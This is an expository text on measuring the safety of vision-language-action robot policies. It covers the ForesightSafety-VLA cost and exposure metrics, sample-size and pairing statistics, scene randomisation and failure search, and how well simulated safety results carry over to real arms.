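*ForesightSafety-VLA* uses the four outcomes and adds two measures of what happens during an episode. It has 66 scenes in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, and covers five robot bodies. The researchers built the scenes by hand from RoboTwin's objects and tasks. They added hazards such as hot cookware, tightened limits on force and distance, or required steps in a certain order, such as opening a container before putting something in it.

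Each scene has constraints of up to five kinds: force, heat, distance to obstacles and edges, distance between the two arms, and the order of steps. For constraint $k$, the simulator computes a margin $q_k(s_t)$ at every step, for instance the gap to a glass minus the smallest gap allowed. Two thresholds divide the margin into three zones:

- **Safe:** $q_k \ge \epsilon_k$
- **Warning:** $0 \le q_k < \epsilon_k$
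- **Violation:** $q_k < 0$

The cumulative cost adds up how far the robot went into the warning zone and beyond:

$$\mathrm{CC} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k} w_k\, g_k\big(\max(0,\ \epsilon_k - q_k(s_t))\big).$$

The weight $w_k$ sets how much each constraint counts, and $g_k$ is a function that grows with depth. The Violation Severity Index keeps only the deepest moment of an episode, whereas this sum includes every moment, even if the robot never breaks a constraint. The risk exposure time counts the steps on which at least one margin is below its warning threshold:

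$$\mathrm{RET} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\,q_k(s_t) < \epsilon_k \text{ for some } k\,\big].$$

Suppose a warning zone is 3 cm deep and has a weight of 1, and the cost at each step equals the arm's depth in the zone in centimetres. One arm spends two steps at the edge of a violation, for a total cost of $2 \times 3 = 6$. Another spends 30 steps 2 mm inside the zone, for a total cost of $30 \times 0.2 = 6$. Their exposure times are 2 and 30 steps, so exposure time distinguishes two arms that have the same total cost.

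Both measures also depend on speed. An arm that follows the same path at half the speed spends twice as many steps near the glass, although a slow touch usually does less damage than a fast one. A short exposure time can therefore mean the arm kept its distance or moved quickly past the glass.

### Results for four models

The table gives the published results for four models, with outcomes in percent. The cost is a normalised average over episodes. The last two columns are calculated from the four outcomes.

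| Model | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Cost | Unsafe share of successes | Unsafe share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42 | 6 | 37 | 15 | 0.18 | 12.5 | 28.8 |
| RDT | 30 | 10 | 34 | 26 | 0.29 | 25.0 | 43.3 |
| Diffusion Policy | 24 | 10 | 34 | 32 | 0.34 | 29.4 | 48.5 |
| ACT | 20 | 12 | 31 | 37 | 0.39 | 37.5 | 54.4 |

OpenVLA-OFT reaches the goal in 48% of episodes and does so unsafely in 6%, so 12.5% of its successes are unsafe. For ACT, the figures are 32% and 12%, so 37.5% of its successes are unsafe.

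ACT's safe success rate is 22 points lower than OpenVLA-OFT's. Counting both successes and failures, 49% of ACT's episodes were unsafe, compared with 21% of OpenVLA-OFT's. ACT also had fewer safe failures, so harmless failure explains none of the gap. In LIBERO-Safety's tests with a hand holding an unfamiliar object, by contrast, most of π0.5's failures involved no collision.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* concludes that stronger models are generally also safer. This holds for these four models and, in a looser comparison, for several others. It doesn't hold in Fan and colleagues' kitchen tests. One possible reason is that *ForesightSafety-VLA* places a hazard near the task by design, so avoiding it takes much the same skill at locating objects as the task does. Many of the kitchen violations were hard contacts, which a policy can make even when it locates a cabinet correctly.

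Heat is the hardest of the five kinds of hazard, with safe success rates of 35% for OpenVLA-OFT and 12% for ACT. The order of steps is the easiest, with rates of 47% and 27%.

Each model ran 50 episodes in each of the 66 scenes, which implies about 3,300 episodes per model. The paper gives no confidence intervals. The gap between OpenVLA-OFT and ACT is probably too wide to be chance, but the four-point gap between Diffusion Policy and ACT could well depend on which scenes the researchers built.

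### What a collision flag misses

In one episode the paper examines closely, the policy succeeds at lifting a pot. The distance margin is in the warning or violation zone for about 60% of the episode, the heat margin for 40% and the force margin for 5%. At least one margin is in one of these zones for 62% of the episode.

A violation flag would record only one event, near the middle of the episode, when the arm came closer to something than the minimum allowed gap. A collision flag might record nothing, because the arm can come too close without touching anything. Neither flag would reflect the arm's long stay near the hot zone, because the arm never crossed the hard limit for heat.

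The separate percentages shouldn't be added, though. The 60% and 40% combine to only 62%, so the two warnings must have overlapped for at least 38% of the episode. The arm was probably in one place that was both too hot and too close to something, and the cumulative cost counts that twice. Some of the exposure may also be unavoidable, since the arm can't lift a pot without going near it. Running a careful planner in the same scene would show how much. The researchers also picked this single episode as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how common such episodes are.

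Exposure time is a better measure of some hazards than others. Force violations are usually so brief that measuring their duration adds little to measuring their depth. In Fan and colleagues' recordings, a pushed object typically stays out of place for 42 steps or more because nobody puts it back, so the figure mostly reflects how early in the episode the arm pushed it. Time matters directly for heat, because things get hotter the longer they stay near a stove.

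### Layout, wording and vision

The researchers then varied the scenes for five policies: π0.5, π0, OpenVLA-OFT, Diffusion Policy and ACT. Layout had three levels, with tighter gaps and added hazards. Wording had five levels, from the standard instruction through paraphrases to ambiguous, dangerous and manipulated instructions. Vision also had five levels, which added changes in lighting, appearance and viewpoint, and finally an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to mislead the network.

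Changing the layout lowered safe success and raised the cost most steeply. Ordinary rewording of instructions made little difference, but ambiguous and manipulated instructions clearly worsened results. As vision got worse, the cost rose before safe success collapsed.

The vision result is perhaps the most informative because changing only the images leaves every object in place, so any increase in the risk score must come from the arm moving differently. This supports the suspicion that small camera faults bring the arm closer to obstacles well before they cause tasks to fail.

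The evidence for the ranking of layout, vision and wording is weaker. Levels of layout change and visual change have no common unit, so smaller steps in layout could have reversed the order. The comparison also uses only 10 of the 66 scenes. The researchers chose those 10 to cover all five kinds of hazard, not at random, so the other 56 might give a different result.

### What a clean record rules out

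Suppose that a policy gets through $n$ episodes without a violation. If the true chance of a violation is $p$ and the episodes are independent, a record this clean has probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still leaves it a 5% chance is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

*CORE-RL* (2026), which studies policies trained by trial and error, uses the same formula with 90% confidence instead of 95%. It finds that 45 clean episodes are enough to rule out a failure rate above 5%. At 95% confidence, this takes 59 clean episodes, or 93 episodes if one has a violation.

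The last column below assumes a household robot that does 20 tasks a day.

| Clean episodes | Highest compatible rate | What that rate would mean at home |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | five violations a day |
| 50 | 5.8% | about one a day |
| 500 | 0.6% | one every eight days |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | one a month |
| 22,000 | 0.014% | one a year |

A complete LIBERO run has 2,000 episodes. Even if a policy finished it without touching anything it shouldn't, that result would not rule out an accident a month. That rate might be acceptable for accidents like nudging a cookie box, but not for accidents involving hot soup.

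### Telling two rates apart

Comparisons need more episodes than most people would guess. For two violation rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number per condition is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

| Rates | Episodes per condition |
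|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 2.7% and 6.3% | 520 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

The second row shows the collision rates in LIBERO-Safety with and without a layout change. If the rise in collisions is real, a test with 150 episodes per condition would detect it only about a third of the time, and one with 300 a little over half the time. Correcting for the six changes the experiment tested raises the requirement from 520 episodes per condition to about 800.

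Success rates are also hard to tell apart. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing 60% from 70% takes about 356 trials per policy. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues report in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) that tests on real robot arms are often limited to 10 to 60 trials. In simulation, *RoboLab* (2026) runs ten episodes per task and warns that this leaves an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 episodes for any claim about a single task. Another survey, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), quotes a warning that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

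A paper should at least report the number of successes and attempts. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy makes a pancake in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17. The success rates are 83% and 65%, but there is still an 11% chance that the second policy is better. With the same success rates and ten times as many attempts, that chance would be close to zero.

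### Many layouts, few repeats

All these numbers hold only if the episodes are independent, and repeats in one layout are not. If a policy repeats its movements so closely that the layout alone determines whether it hits something, 50 episodes in each of ten layouts amount to ten observations. If all 500 are clean, the highest collision rate compatible with that result is 26%, rather than the 0.6% that 500 layouts with one episode each would give. For real policies, the figure falls somewhere in between.

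The same reasoning applies to anything that several episodes share. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* says that the sample size for a claim about unfamiliar objects should be the number of objects, not the number of attempts. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory, treats a whole run as one observation because each job starts with the scene as the last job left it.

Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, measured the effect on real robots. Two robots in two laboratories opened the doors and drawers of randomly arranged IKEA shelves in 568 attempts. The four-legged Spot opened an average of 87.9% of drawers over six arrangements, and the wheeled Stretch opened 63.5% over eight. But Spot opened only 65.0% in one small subset of arrangements, and Stretch opened 70.7% in another, so a tester who happened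 to use only those subsets would have wrongly ranked Stretch above Spot.

The two robots made 376 attempts at drawers, but the 95% interval for the difference between the robots still runs from 4 to 45 points. If all the attempts had been independent, the uncertainty would have been about 9 points either way instead of 20. More attempts at the same few shelves would barely have narrowed the interval.

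Repeats do make sense when a new layout is expensive. If setting one up costs $c_L$ and an episode costs $c_E$, the most precise average for the money comes from

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{c_L}{c_E}\cdot\frac{\text{variance within layouts}}{\text{variance between layouts}}}$$

episodes in each. For the invented policy with one bad layout in ten, the ratio of variances is 2.4. If rearranging a real kitchen takes 20 times as long as one attempt, the best choice is about seven attempts per arrangement. In simulation, a new layout costs next to nothing, so the answer is one. (That gives the best average but can't show which layouts are bad. A tester who wants to know that should go back and repeat the ones where something went wrong.)

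*JustRUA* (2026), a study of language models that operate robots, repeats the tasks whose scores vary most. It runs 19 of its 42 tasks once and uses the remaining episodes for the other 23. Its overall score varies less with these 111 episodes than with the 126 needed to run every task three times. Allocating repeats this way would be risky for safety testing, because a layout that causes a violation in 5% of episodes has a 66% chance of showing none in eight episodes, and would then seem to need no more testing.

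### Starting both conditions from the same state

A comparison gets cheaper if both conditions start from the same states. Some starting states are harder than others, and when both conditions face the same hard ones, that part of the variation cancels. The variance of the difference between two scores is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B),$$

so pairing helps as long as the two tend to go well or badly together, as *DC-Ada* (2026) notes for simulated robot teams.

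The usual test for yes-or-no outcomes is McNemar's test, which *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) applies to real robot trials. The test ignores every pair in which both episodes end the same way. If the change to the scene makes no difference, each remaining pair is equally likely to go either way. The probability that six such pairs all go the same way, for example with a collision only in the changed scene, is then $2 \times (1/2)^6$, or 3.1%.

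The number of episodes this saves when comparing 2.7% with 6.3% depends on how many of the original collisions happen again in the changed scene.

| Original collisions that happen again | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| no more than by chance | 520 |
| half | 380 |
| all | 220 |

Pairing can also make a comparison of two policies less precise than an unpaired one, because the covariance between their results can be negative. This happens when the policies usually take different paths and layouts that are bad for one are good for the other. For example, a plate that blocks one path may leave the other clear. Gläßer and colleagues calculate that sharing half of the shelves would cut the smallest detectable difference for drawers from 23 to 18 points, but this assumes that a difficult shelf is equally difficult for both robots.

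To pair trials on real hardware, the TRI LBM Team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, laid a picture of the desired starting scene over the live camera image so that operators could put every object back in its place. The operators didn't know which policy they were testing. The team ran 50 real episodes for each task, policy and condition, and 200 in simulation.

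### Stopping early and measuring gaps

A tester who checks the result after every episode and stops at the first significant difference will find differences that don't exist. Snyder and colleagues offer a test that allows such checking. It starts with a stake of 1 and after each pair of episodes multiplies it by

$$1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0),$$

where $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the two policies' scores between 0 and 1, and $\xi$ is a bet between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier pairs. If the new policy isn't better, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore stop as soon as it does. On existing robot data, this saved up to 70% of the episodes that a test of fixed size needs.

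Part of the saving comes from scores that record partial progress instead of only success or failure. The same idea should help with safety. For the arm that passes a plate at 3 cm on average, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, a fault that brings it half a centimetre closer raises collisions from 0.1% to 0.6%. Detecting this fault takes about 2,500 episodes per condition by counting collisions, but about 63 by comparing average gaps.

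The average gap can give an early warning from fewer episodes, but a claim about the collision rate still needs enough episodes to estimate it from a count of collisions. A fault that makes the arm less steady could leave the average gap at 3 cm and still cause more collisions, because more episodes would have gaps far from the average.

### When changes combine

Testing changes in combination multiplies the number of episodes needed. For example, a tester might have six changes that can each be switched on or off, and want each comparison with the unchanged scene to be able to detect a rise from 2.7% to 6.3%. The episode numbers below include the correction for multiple comparisons.

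| Scenes tested, including the unchanged one | Episodes in each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| each change alone: 7 | 800 | 5,600 |
| each pair of changes: 16 | 940 | 15,000 |
| every combination: 64 | 1,160 | 74,000 |

Testing all six changes takes fewer episodes if the simulator switches each one on or off at random in every episode. Out of 1,600 episodes, about 800 will then have a moved camera, about 800 will have a new layout, and so on for the other changes, so all six comparisons can use the same episodes. The drawback is that each effect is an average over scenes in which other things have also changed, though that may be closer to a real kitchen.

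### The average and the worst condition

The average over conditions is the right figure for predicting next year's damage claims for a company with thousands of robots in a known mix of homes. For a single household, or when the mix is unknown, the result for the worst condition should be reported as well. That result matters most where a violation could injure someone, because safe operation in other homes doesn't make up for a burn in one. ACT's safe success rate, for example, is 20% on average but 12% around hot objects.

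*RoboRecover* (2026) tests whether policies can recover from a disturbance. It reports one average that weights every scenario equally and another that weights nine kinds of disturbance equally. If the two differ much, the result depends on how many scenarios of each kind the test contains.

The violation rate measured in the worst condition can overstate the risk there. Suppose a policy has a true violation rate of 5% in each of ten conditions, and a tester runs 50 episodes in each. By chance alone, the worst of the ten will show a rate of about 10% on average, and testing more conditions pushes that figure higher. Running the worst condition again with new episodes and publishing the second rate corrects for this. When layouts are drawn at random, there is no fixed list from which to pick the worst, so it is better to report the share of layouts whose violation rate is above a tolerable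 level.

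## From randomised simulation to real robots

The share of bad layouts also depends on the distribution the tester draws them from, which in a simulator the designer has to choose. Designers make very different choices for the same kind of fault. LIBERO-Plus moves the camera by up to 75° around the scene, while LIBERO-Infinity shifts it by up to 10 cm, which is about 6° at a distance of 1 m. At most one of these ranges can match how much cameras move in real kitchens. For image noise, designers typically pick a few strengths of each filter, from barely visible to almost unusable.

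Practical limits also restrict what gets randomised. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 200 simulated household tasks that vary object positions only within a part of the table the arm can reach. The software also checks each starting arrangement against the task's safety rules and draws another if a rule is already broken, for example because a cup has fallen over. This avoids penalising the policy for problems it didn't cause, but it also means the policy never has to work around a problem present at the start.

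### Ranges and frequencies

The simplest way to choose a value within a range is a uniform draw, which makes every value equally likely, but in real kitchens and factories some values are more common than others. Suppose a policy fails whenever its camera has turned by more than 10°. If a test draws the angle uniformly between −15° and 15°, the policy fails in a third of episodes. If the errors of real camera brackets follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3°, fewer than one robot in 1,000 has a camera turned that far.

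For obstacles, uniform sampling can err in the other direction. If a simulator places a glass uniformly at random in a 60 × 60 cm square, the glass lands within 10 cm of a given point in at most 9% of scenes, but people laying a table put the glass next to the plate nearly every time.

A tester who knows the real frequencies can correct for this. Let $u(s)$ be how often the test draws scene $s$, and $p(s)$ how often the scene occurs in use. The average violation rate in use is then

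$$\bar v = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim u}\!\left[v(s)\,\frac{p(s)}{u(s)}\right].$$

An engineer could estimate $p$ for a factory by watching one workstation for a few weeks, but estimating it for homes would require measurements from many kitchens.

The correction also fails for any scene that the test never draws, because $u(s)$ is zero there. LIBERO-Infinity keeps objects more than 10 cm apart, so reweighting its results cannot estimate performance on a crowded table.

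A scene can also lie inside the range and still rarely come up. Suppose a policy hits a glass only when the glass stands in certain places, the camera is turned in certain directions and the lighting is poor, and each condition holds independently in one tenth of random scenes. All three occur together in one scene in 1,000, so a tester needs about 3,000 random scenes for a 95% chance of seeing the combination at least once.

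### Searching for scenes that fail

Instead of waiting for such a scene, a tester can look for it. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) compares three ways of generating altered scenes for LIBERO's Spatial suite:

- Randomisation varies the default scenes and takes no account of the results.
- CMA-ES, a standard optimisation method, draws a batch of scenes, keeps those where the policy did worst, and moves and reshapes its distribution towards them.
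- Q-DEG, the study's own method, looks for scenes that make the policy fail and also differ from one another.

Randomisation found few failures in OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. CMA-ES and Q-DEG found similar numbers of feasible scenes in which the policy failed, but those from CMA-ES clustered around a few arrangements. A developer who fixed those few might then think the policy had no other failures. Q-DEG's advantage was clearest for π0.5, whose failures are harder to find. Fine-tuning on Q-DEG's scenes also made the policy steer the gripper towards the bowl more consistently instead of towards fixed places, though performance on the original tasks dropped slightly.

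The comparison is a little unfair to random sampling, because the random scenes stayed close to LIBERO's defaults. When LIBERO-PRO moved objects further, π0.5 failed most of the time without any search, so part of the search's success came from moving further from the default scenes. The study also searched for failed tasks, so a tester looking for collisions would have to search for something else, such as a small gap between the arm and a glass.

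The gap has another advantage, since it allows a search that also estimates how common the bad scenes are. Here is how it would go for the one-in-1,000 combination, with invented gaps:

- The tester draws 500 random scenes and notes the smallest gap in each. In the closest tenth, it is under 8 cm.
- Starting from those 50 scenes, the tester makes small random changes to get 500 scenes that all have a gap under 8 cm, in the same proportions as in the original range. In a tenth of these, the gap is under 3 cm.
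- The tester repeats this from the new closest tenth. In a tenth of the third batch, the arm touches the glass.

The estimated frequency is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$, or one in 1,000. Engineers use this method, subset simulation, to estimate the risk of rare structural failures. At best, the 1,500 episodes give a standard error of about a quarter of the estimate. With 1,500 purely random scenes, it would be about 80%, because only one or two of them would contain a collision. (The method works less well if the same scene gives very different gaps from one run to the next.)

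### Contacts, soft objects and people

Even when a tester chooses the scenes well, a simulator still calculates what happens in them. *LIBERO-Safety* lists the main weaknesses of its simulator. The physics engine only approximates contact, friction and the deformation of soft objects, and the simulator doesn't fully reproduce hardware delays. The simulated people lack the unpredictability of real ones, and the images don't fully reproduce shifting light, reflections on objects or camera motion blur.

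These errors can make a policy look either more dangerous or safer than it is. A simulated hand that is too rigid may make the gripper's contact force look too high, while a bottle with too much friction under it may stay upright after a nudge that would topple a real one. The direction of the error may differ from task to task, so researchers can't simply add a safety margin to a simulated collision rate.

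The appendix of *LIBERO-Safety* also describes a test on a real arm, with a filter that corrects the policy's planned movements near obstacles. Its barrier is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a required distance,

$$h = d - d_{\text{safe}}.$$

Like AEGIS, the filter changes the planned movements as little as possible while limiting how fast the barrier may shrink. AEGIS corrects one movement at a time, and the appendix argues that this can make a VLA's motion jittery. The new filter corrects the whole sequence of $H$ predicted movements together. With $u_k$ for the corrected movements and $\hat u_k$ for the planned ones, it minimises

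$$\sum_k \|u_k-\hat u_k\|^2 + \lambda\sum_k\|u_k-u_{k-1}\|^2 + \rho\sum_k \xi_k$$

subject to

$$h_{k+1} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_k - \xi_k, \qquad \xi_k \ge 0.$$

The second term penalises abrupt changes from one movement to the next. If every $\xi_k$ is zero, the barrier shrinks by at most a fraction $\gamma$ per movement. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a starting margin of 10 cm, the arm would still have at least about 3.5 cm after ten movements.

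But the filter can also set $\xi_k$ to a positive value, which lets the arm come closer at a penalty set by $\rho$. This keeps the calculation from failing when no permitted movement exists, but the filter then only discourages collisions and doesn't strictly forbid them.

In the test, π0 had to put a blue bowl on a white plate with a fragile bottle in the way. The arm knocked the bottle over without the filter, but went around it and finished the task when the filter was on. The test covered only one policy, one task and one obstacle, and the appendix doesn't give the number of trials, any rates, or an explanation of how the robot located the bottle, which is the step that AEGIS had trouble with. The demonstration shows that the filter can work on a real arm, but it can't be used to estimate a collision rate.

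### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

Researchers test how much a simulator's errors matter by running the same policies in simulation and on real robots. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* with SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common robot set-ups. They placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and matched the simulated arm's colours to the real one's. They also adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until replayed movements followed the real path. With the real controller's values, the simulated arm had missed a can that the real one picked up.

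They used two measures of agreement. The Pearson correlation is 1 when the simulated and real success rates lie on a rising straight line, and around 0 when they are unrelated. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) counts ranking mistakes by how much they matter. If $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, it is

$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\,|R_i-R_j|\;\mathbf{1}[\text{simulation misorders } i \text{ and } j].$$

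Swapping two policies in the ranking raises the metric a lot if one is good and the other useless, but hardly at all if they differ by only one point on real robots.

The table gives the Pearson correlations for six trained policies on the first of the two robots. In the second row, the simulator varies the scene's appearance heavily, and the score is an average over the variants.

| Simulated images | Picking up a can | Moving one object near another | Drawers | Average |
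|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the real scene | 0.976 | 0.855 | 0.942 | 0.924 |
| Randomised | 0.960 | 0.887 | 0.486 | 0.778 |

Randomised scenes predicted real performance less well than one careful copy of the real scene, mostly because of the drawers. That makes sense for predicting the score in that one laboratory. Nobody measured how well either approach predicts an average over many kitchens, so the result doesn't show that randomised scenes are worse for that purpose.

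SIMPLER also predicted some weaknesses. New table colours lowered success by 4% on the real robot and 2% in simulation, while new patterned tables lowered it by 25% on the real robot and 24% in simulation. One policy was more sensitive than another to changes in the simulated arm's appearance, and it was again the more sensitive of the two when Li and colleagues later wrapped the real arm in gift paper.

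The choice of policies made high correlations easier to get, though. Three of the six are the same model, RT-1, at the beginning of training, 15% of the way through and at the end, and a simulator doesn't have to be very good to tell those apart. Li and colleagues say they don't intend the simulator to replace real trials.

Later comparisons are less favourable to SIMPLER. *AutoEval* (2025), which automates trials on a real arm, found that its own results matched trials run by people more closely than SIMPLER's did. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) then compared three simulators on nine tasks with five policies (π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and two versions of GR00T), using 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real episodes. These are the Pearson correlations between simulated and real success under each kind of change.

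| Simulator | Lighting and image quality | Layout | Instruction | Unseen objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.672 | 0.865 | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.785 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.241 | 0.858 | 0.987 | 0.814 | 0.725 |
| SIMPLER | 0.701 | 0.420 | 0.086 | not tested | 0.402 |

SIMPLER has the highest correlation of the three for lighting and image quality, but the lowest for layout and instructions.

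Five policies are very few points for a correlation. The 95% confidence interval for REALM's 0.865 on layout runs from about −0.07 to 0.99, so the order of the three simulators is far from certain.

The study also found that, on the real robot, unseen objects hurt performance most, followed by layout changes, with lighting and image quality last. REALM reproduced this ranking, but in VLA-Arena, layout changes hurt performance most. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena might therefore work on the wrong weakness.

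Briefly fine-tuning the policies on data from REALM raised the benchmark's average correlation from 0.785 to 0.878. The study warns against too much fine-tuning because a policy may then fit fixed movements, which would hide how badly it generalises, the same problem as in LIBERO.

### Agreement on success and on violations

All these figures concern success, as do other recent comparisons. *H2RBench* (2026) correlates success rates over 16 pairs of method and task, and *SimFoundry* (2026) uses success or a measure of reward. A simulator could pass every such test and still get collisions wrong.

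In simulated tests by Peng and colleagues, software checks each task's safety rules at every step, such as closing a jar before lifting it or not toppling anything, and lets the episode continue after a violation. The team then ran three fine-tuned policies on a real Franka arm in two scenes. In one, the arm fetches an object from among crowded tableware, and in the other, it opens a drawer and keeps its path clear. Half the runs used the usual scene, and the other half changed the target's appearance or moved the objects.

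The table shows how many of 30 episodes succeeded and how many broke a rule. An episode can do both.

| Scene and policy | Successes, simulated | Successes, real | Violations, simulated | Violations, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tableware, usual: π0.5 | 24 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Tableware, usual: π0 | 23 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Tableware, usual: GR00T N1.6 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Tableware, changed: π0.5 | 18 | 27 | 0 | 17 |
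| Tableware, changed: π0 | 15 | 18 | 0 | 20 |
| Tableware, changed: GR00T N1.6 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Drawer, usual: π0.5 | 13 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| Drawer, usual: π0 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Drawer, usual: GR00T N1.6 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 21 |
| Drawer, changed: π0.5 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| Drawer, changed: π0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| Drawer, changed: GR00T N1.6 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 4 |

Over the twelve rows, the correlation between simulation and reality is 0.91 for success, 0.88 for safe success and 0.09 for violations.

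The changed tableware scene is the most worrying case. The simulator recorded no violations in 90 episodes, while the real arm had 53. More simulated episodes wouldn't have helped. In the full benchmark, four fine-tuned policies ran 3,300 simulated tableware episodes without a violation, which would normally put the rate below about 0.1%. In the usual scene, the simulator and the real arm nearly agreed, with 0 and 4 violations in 90 episodes, so checking only that scene would have made the simulator seem reliable.

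π0.5 even succeeded more often on the real arm than in simulation after the change, in 27 episodes instead of 18. But 14 of the 27 successes were unsafe.

Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer but not how unsafe each policy is. The first claim goes further than their results support. The three policies rank the same by safe success in simulation and on the real arm, but that score also rewards being good at the task. The policy with the higher violation rate in simulation also had the higher rate on the real arm in only two of six comparisons.

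The 0.09 correlation is also uncertain. The real scenes only roughly matched the simulated ones. Software judged violations in simulation, but a person judged them on the real arm and may have counted things the software didn't. With only twelve rows, the margin of error is wide enough that the true correlation could be a moderate 0.6. Some unsafe behaviour did carry over. Both in simulation and on the real arm, GR00T knocked an object over and then opened the drawer.

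### Affordable tests and real sites

The main argument for simulation is that it saves time. In the earlier example, ruling out more than one accident a year took 22,000 episodes without an accident. At two minutes each, that is 733 hours on a real arm, or about 18 working weeks, and a new version of the policy would need all 22,000 again. Some tests are also too dangerous to run on real hardware, such as measuring how often a policy hits a person's hand. A simulator can run thousands of such scenes overnight, and each collision gives engineers a specific case to check.

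Real trials are useful because a rate measured in simulation is only as accurate as the simulator's model of contact, and the tableware result shows how large the error can be. Each real site also has its own table, lighting and people, which no general benchmark includes.

How far simulation can reduce the number of real trials depends on how well the two agree. Suppose that a tester runs some scenes on both sides and many more from the same range in simulation alone. The extra simulated results can correct for an unlucky choice of real scenes. At best, this multiplies the variance of the estimated real rate by

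$$1 - r^2,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between simulated and real outcomes in the same scene. With a correlation of 0.9, 19 real trials would do the work of 100. With 0.09, it would take 99. (The ManiGuard figure compares averages over 30 episodes rather than single scenes, so it is only a rough guide.)

Industrial safety standards start from the actual installation. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, the workpieces and the surroundings. Whoever builds the application has to identify its hazards, assess and reduce the risks, and verify that the protective measures work. These measures include fences, stops that trigger when someone comes too close, and limits on speed and force.

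These measures can protect people whatever movement the policy outputs, so the safety claim doesn't have to depend on the policy's collision rate. That is a large advantage over testing a neural network until it seems safe enough. But the standard is about injuries to people in industrial settings and doesn't cover household robots. A force limit that protects a person's arm also won't stop a robot from pushing a wine glass off the table.
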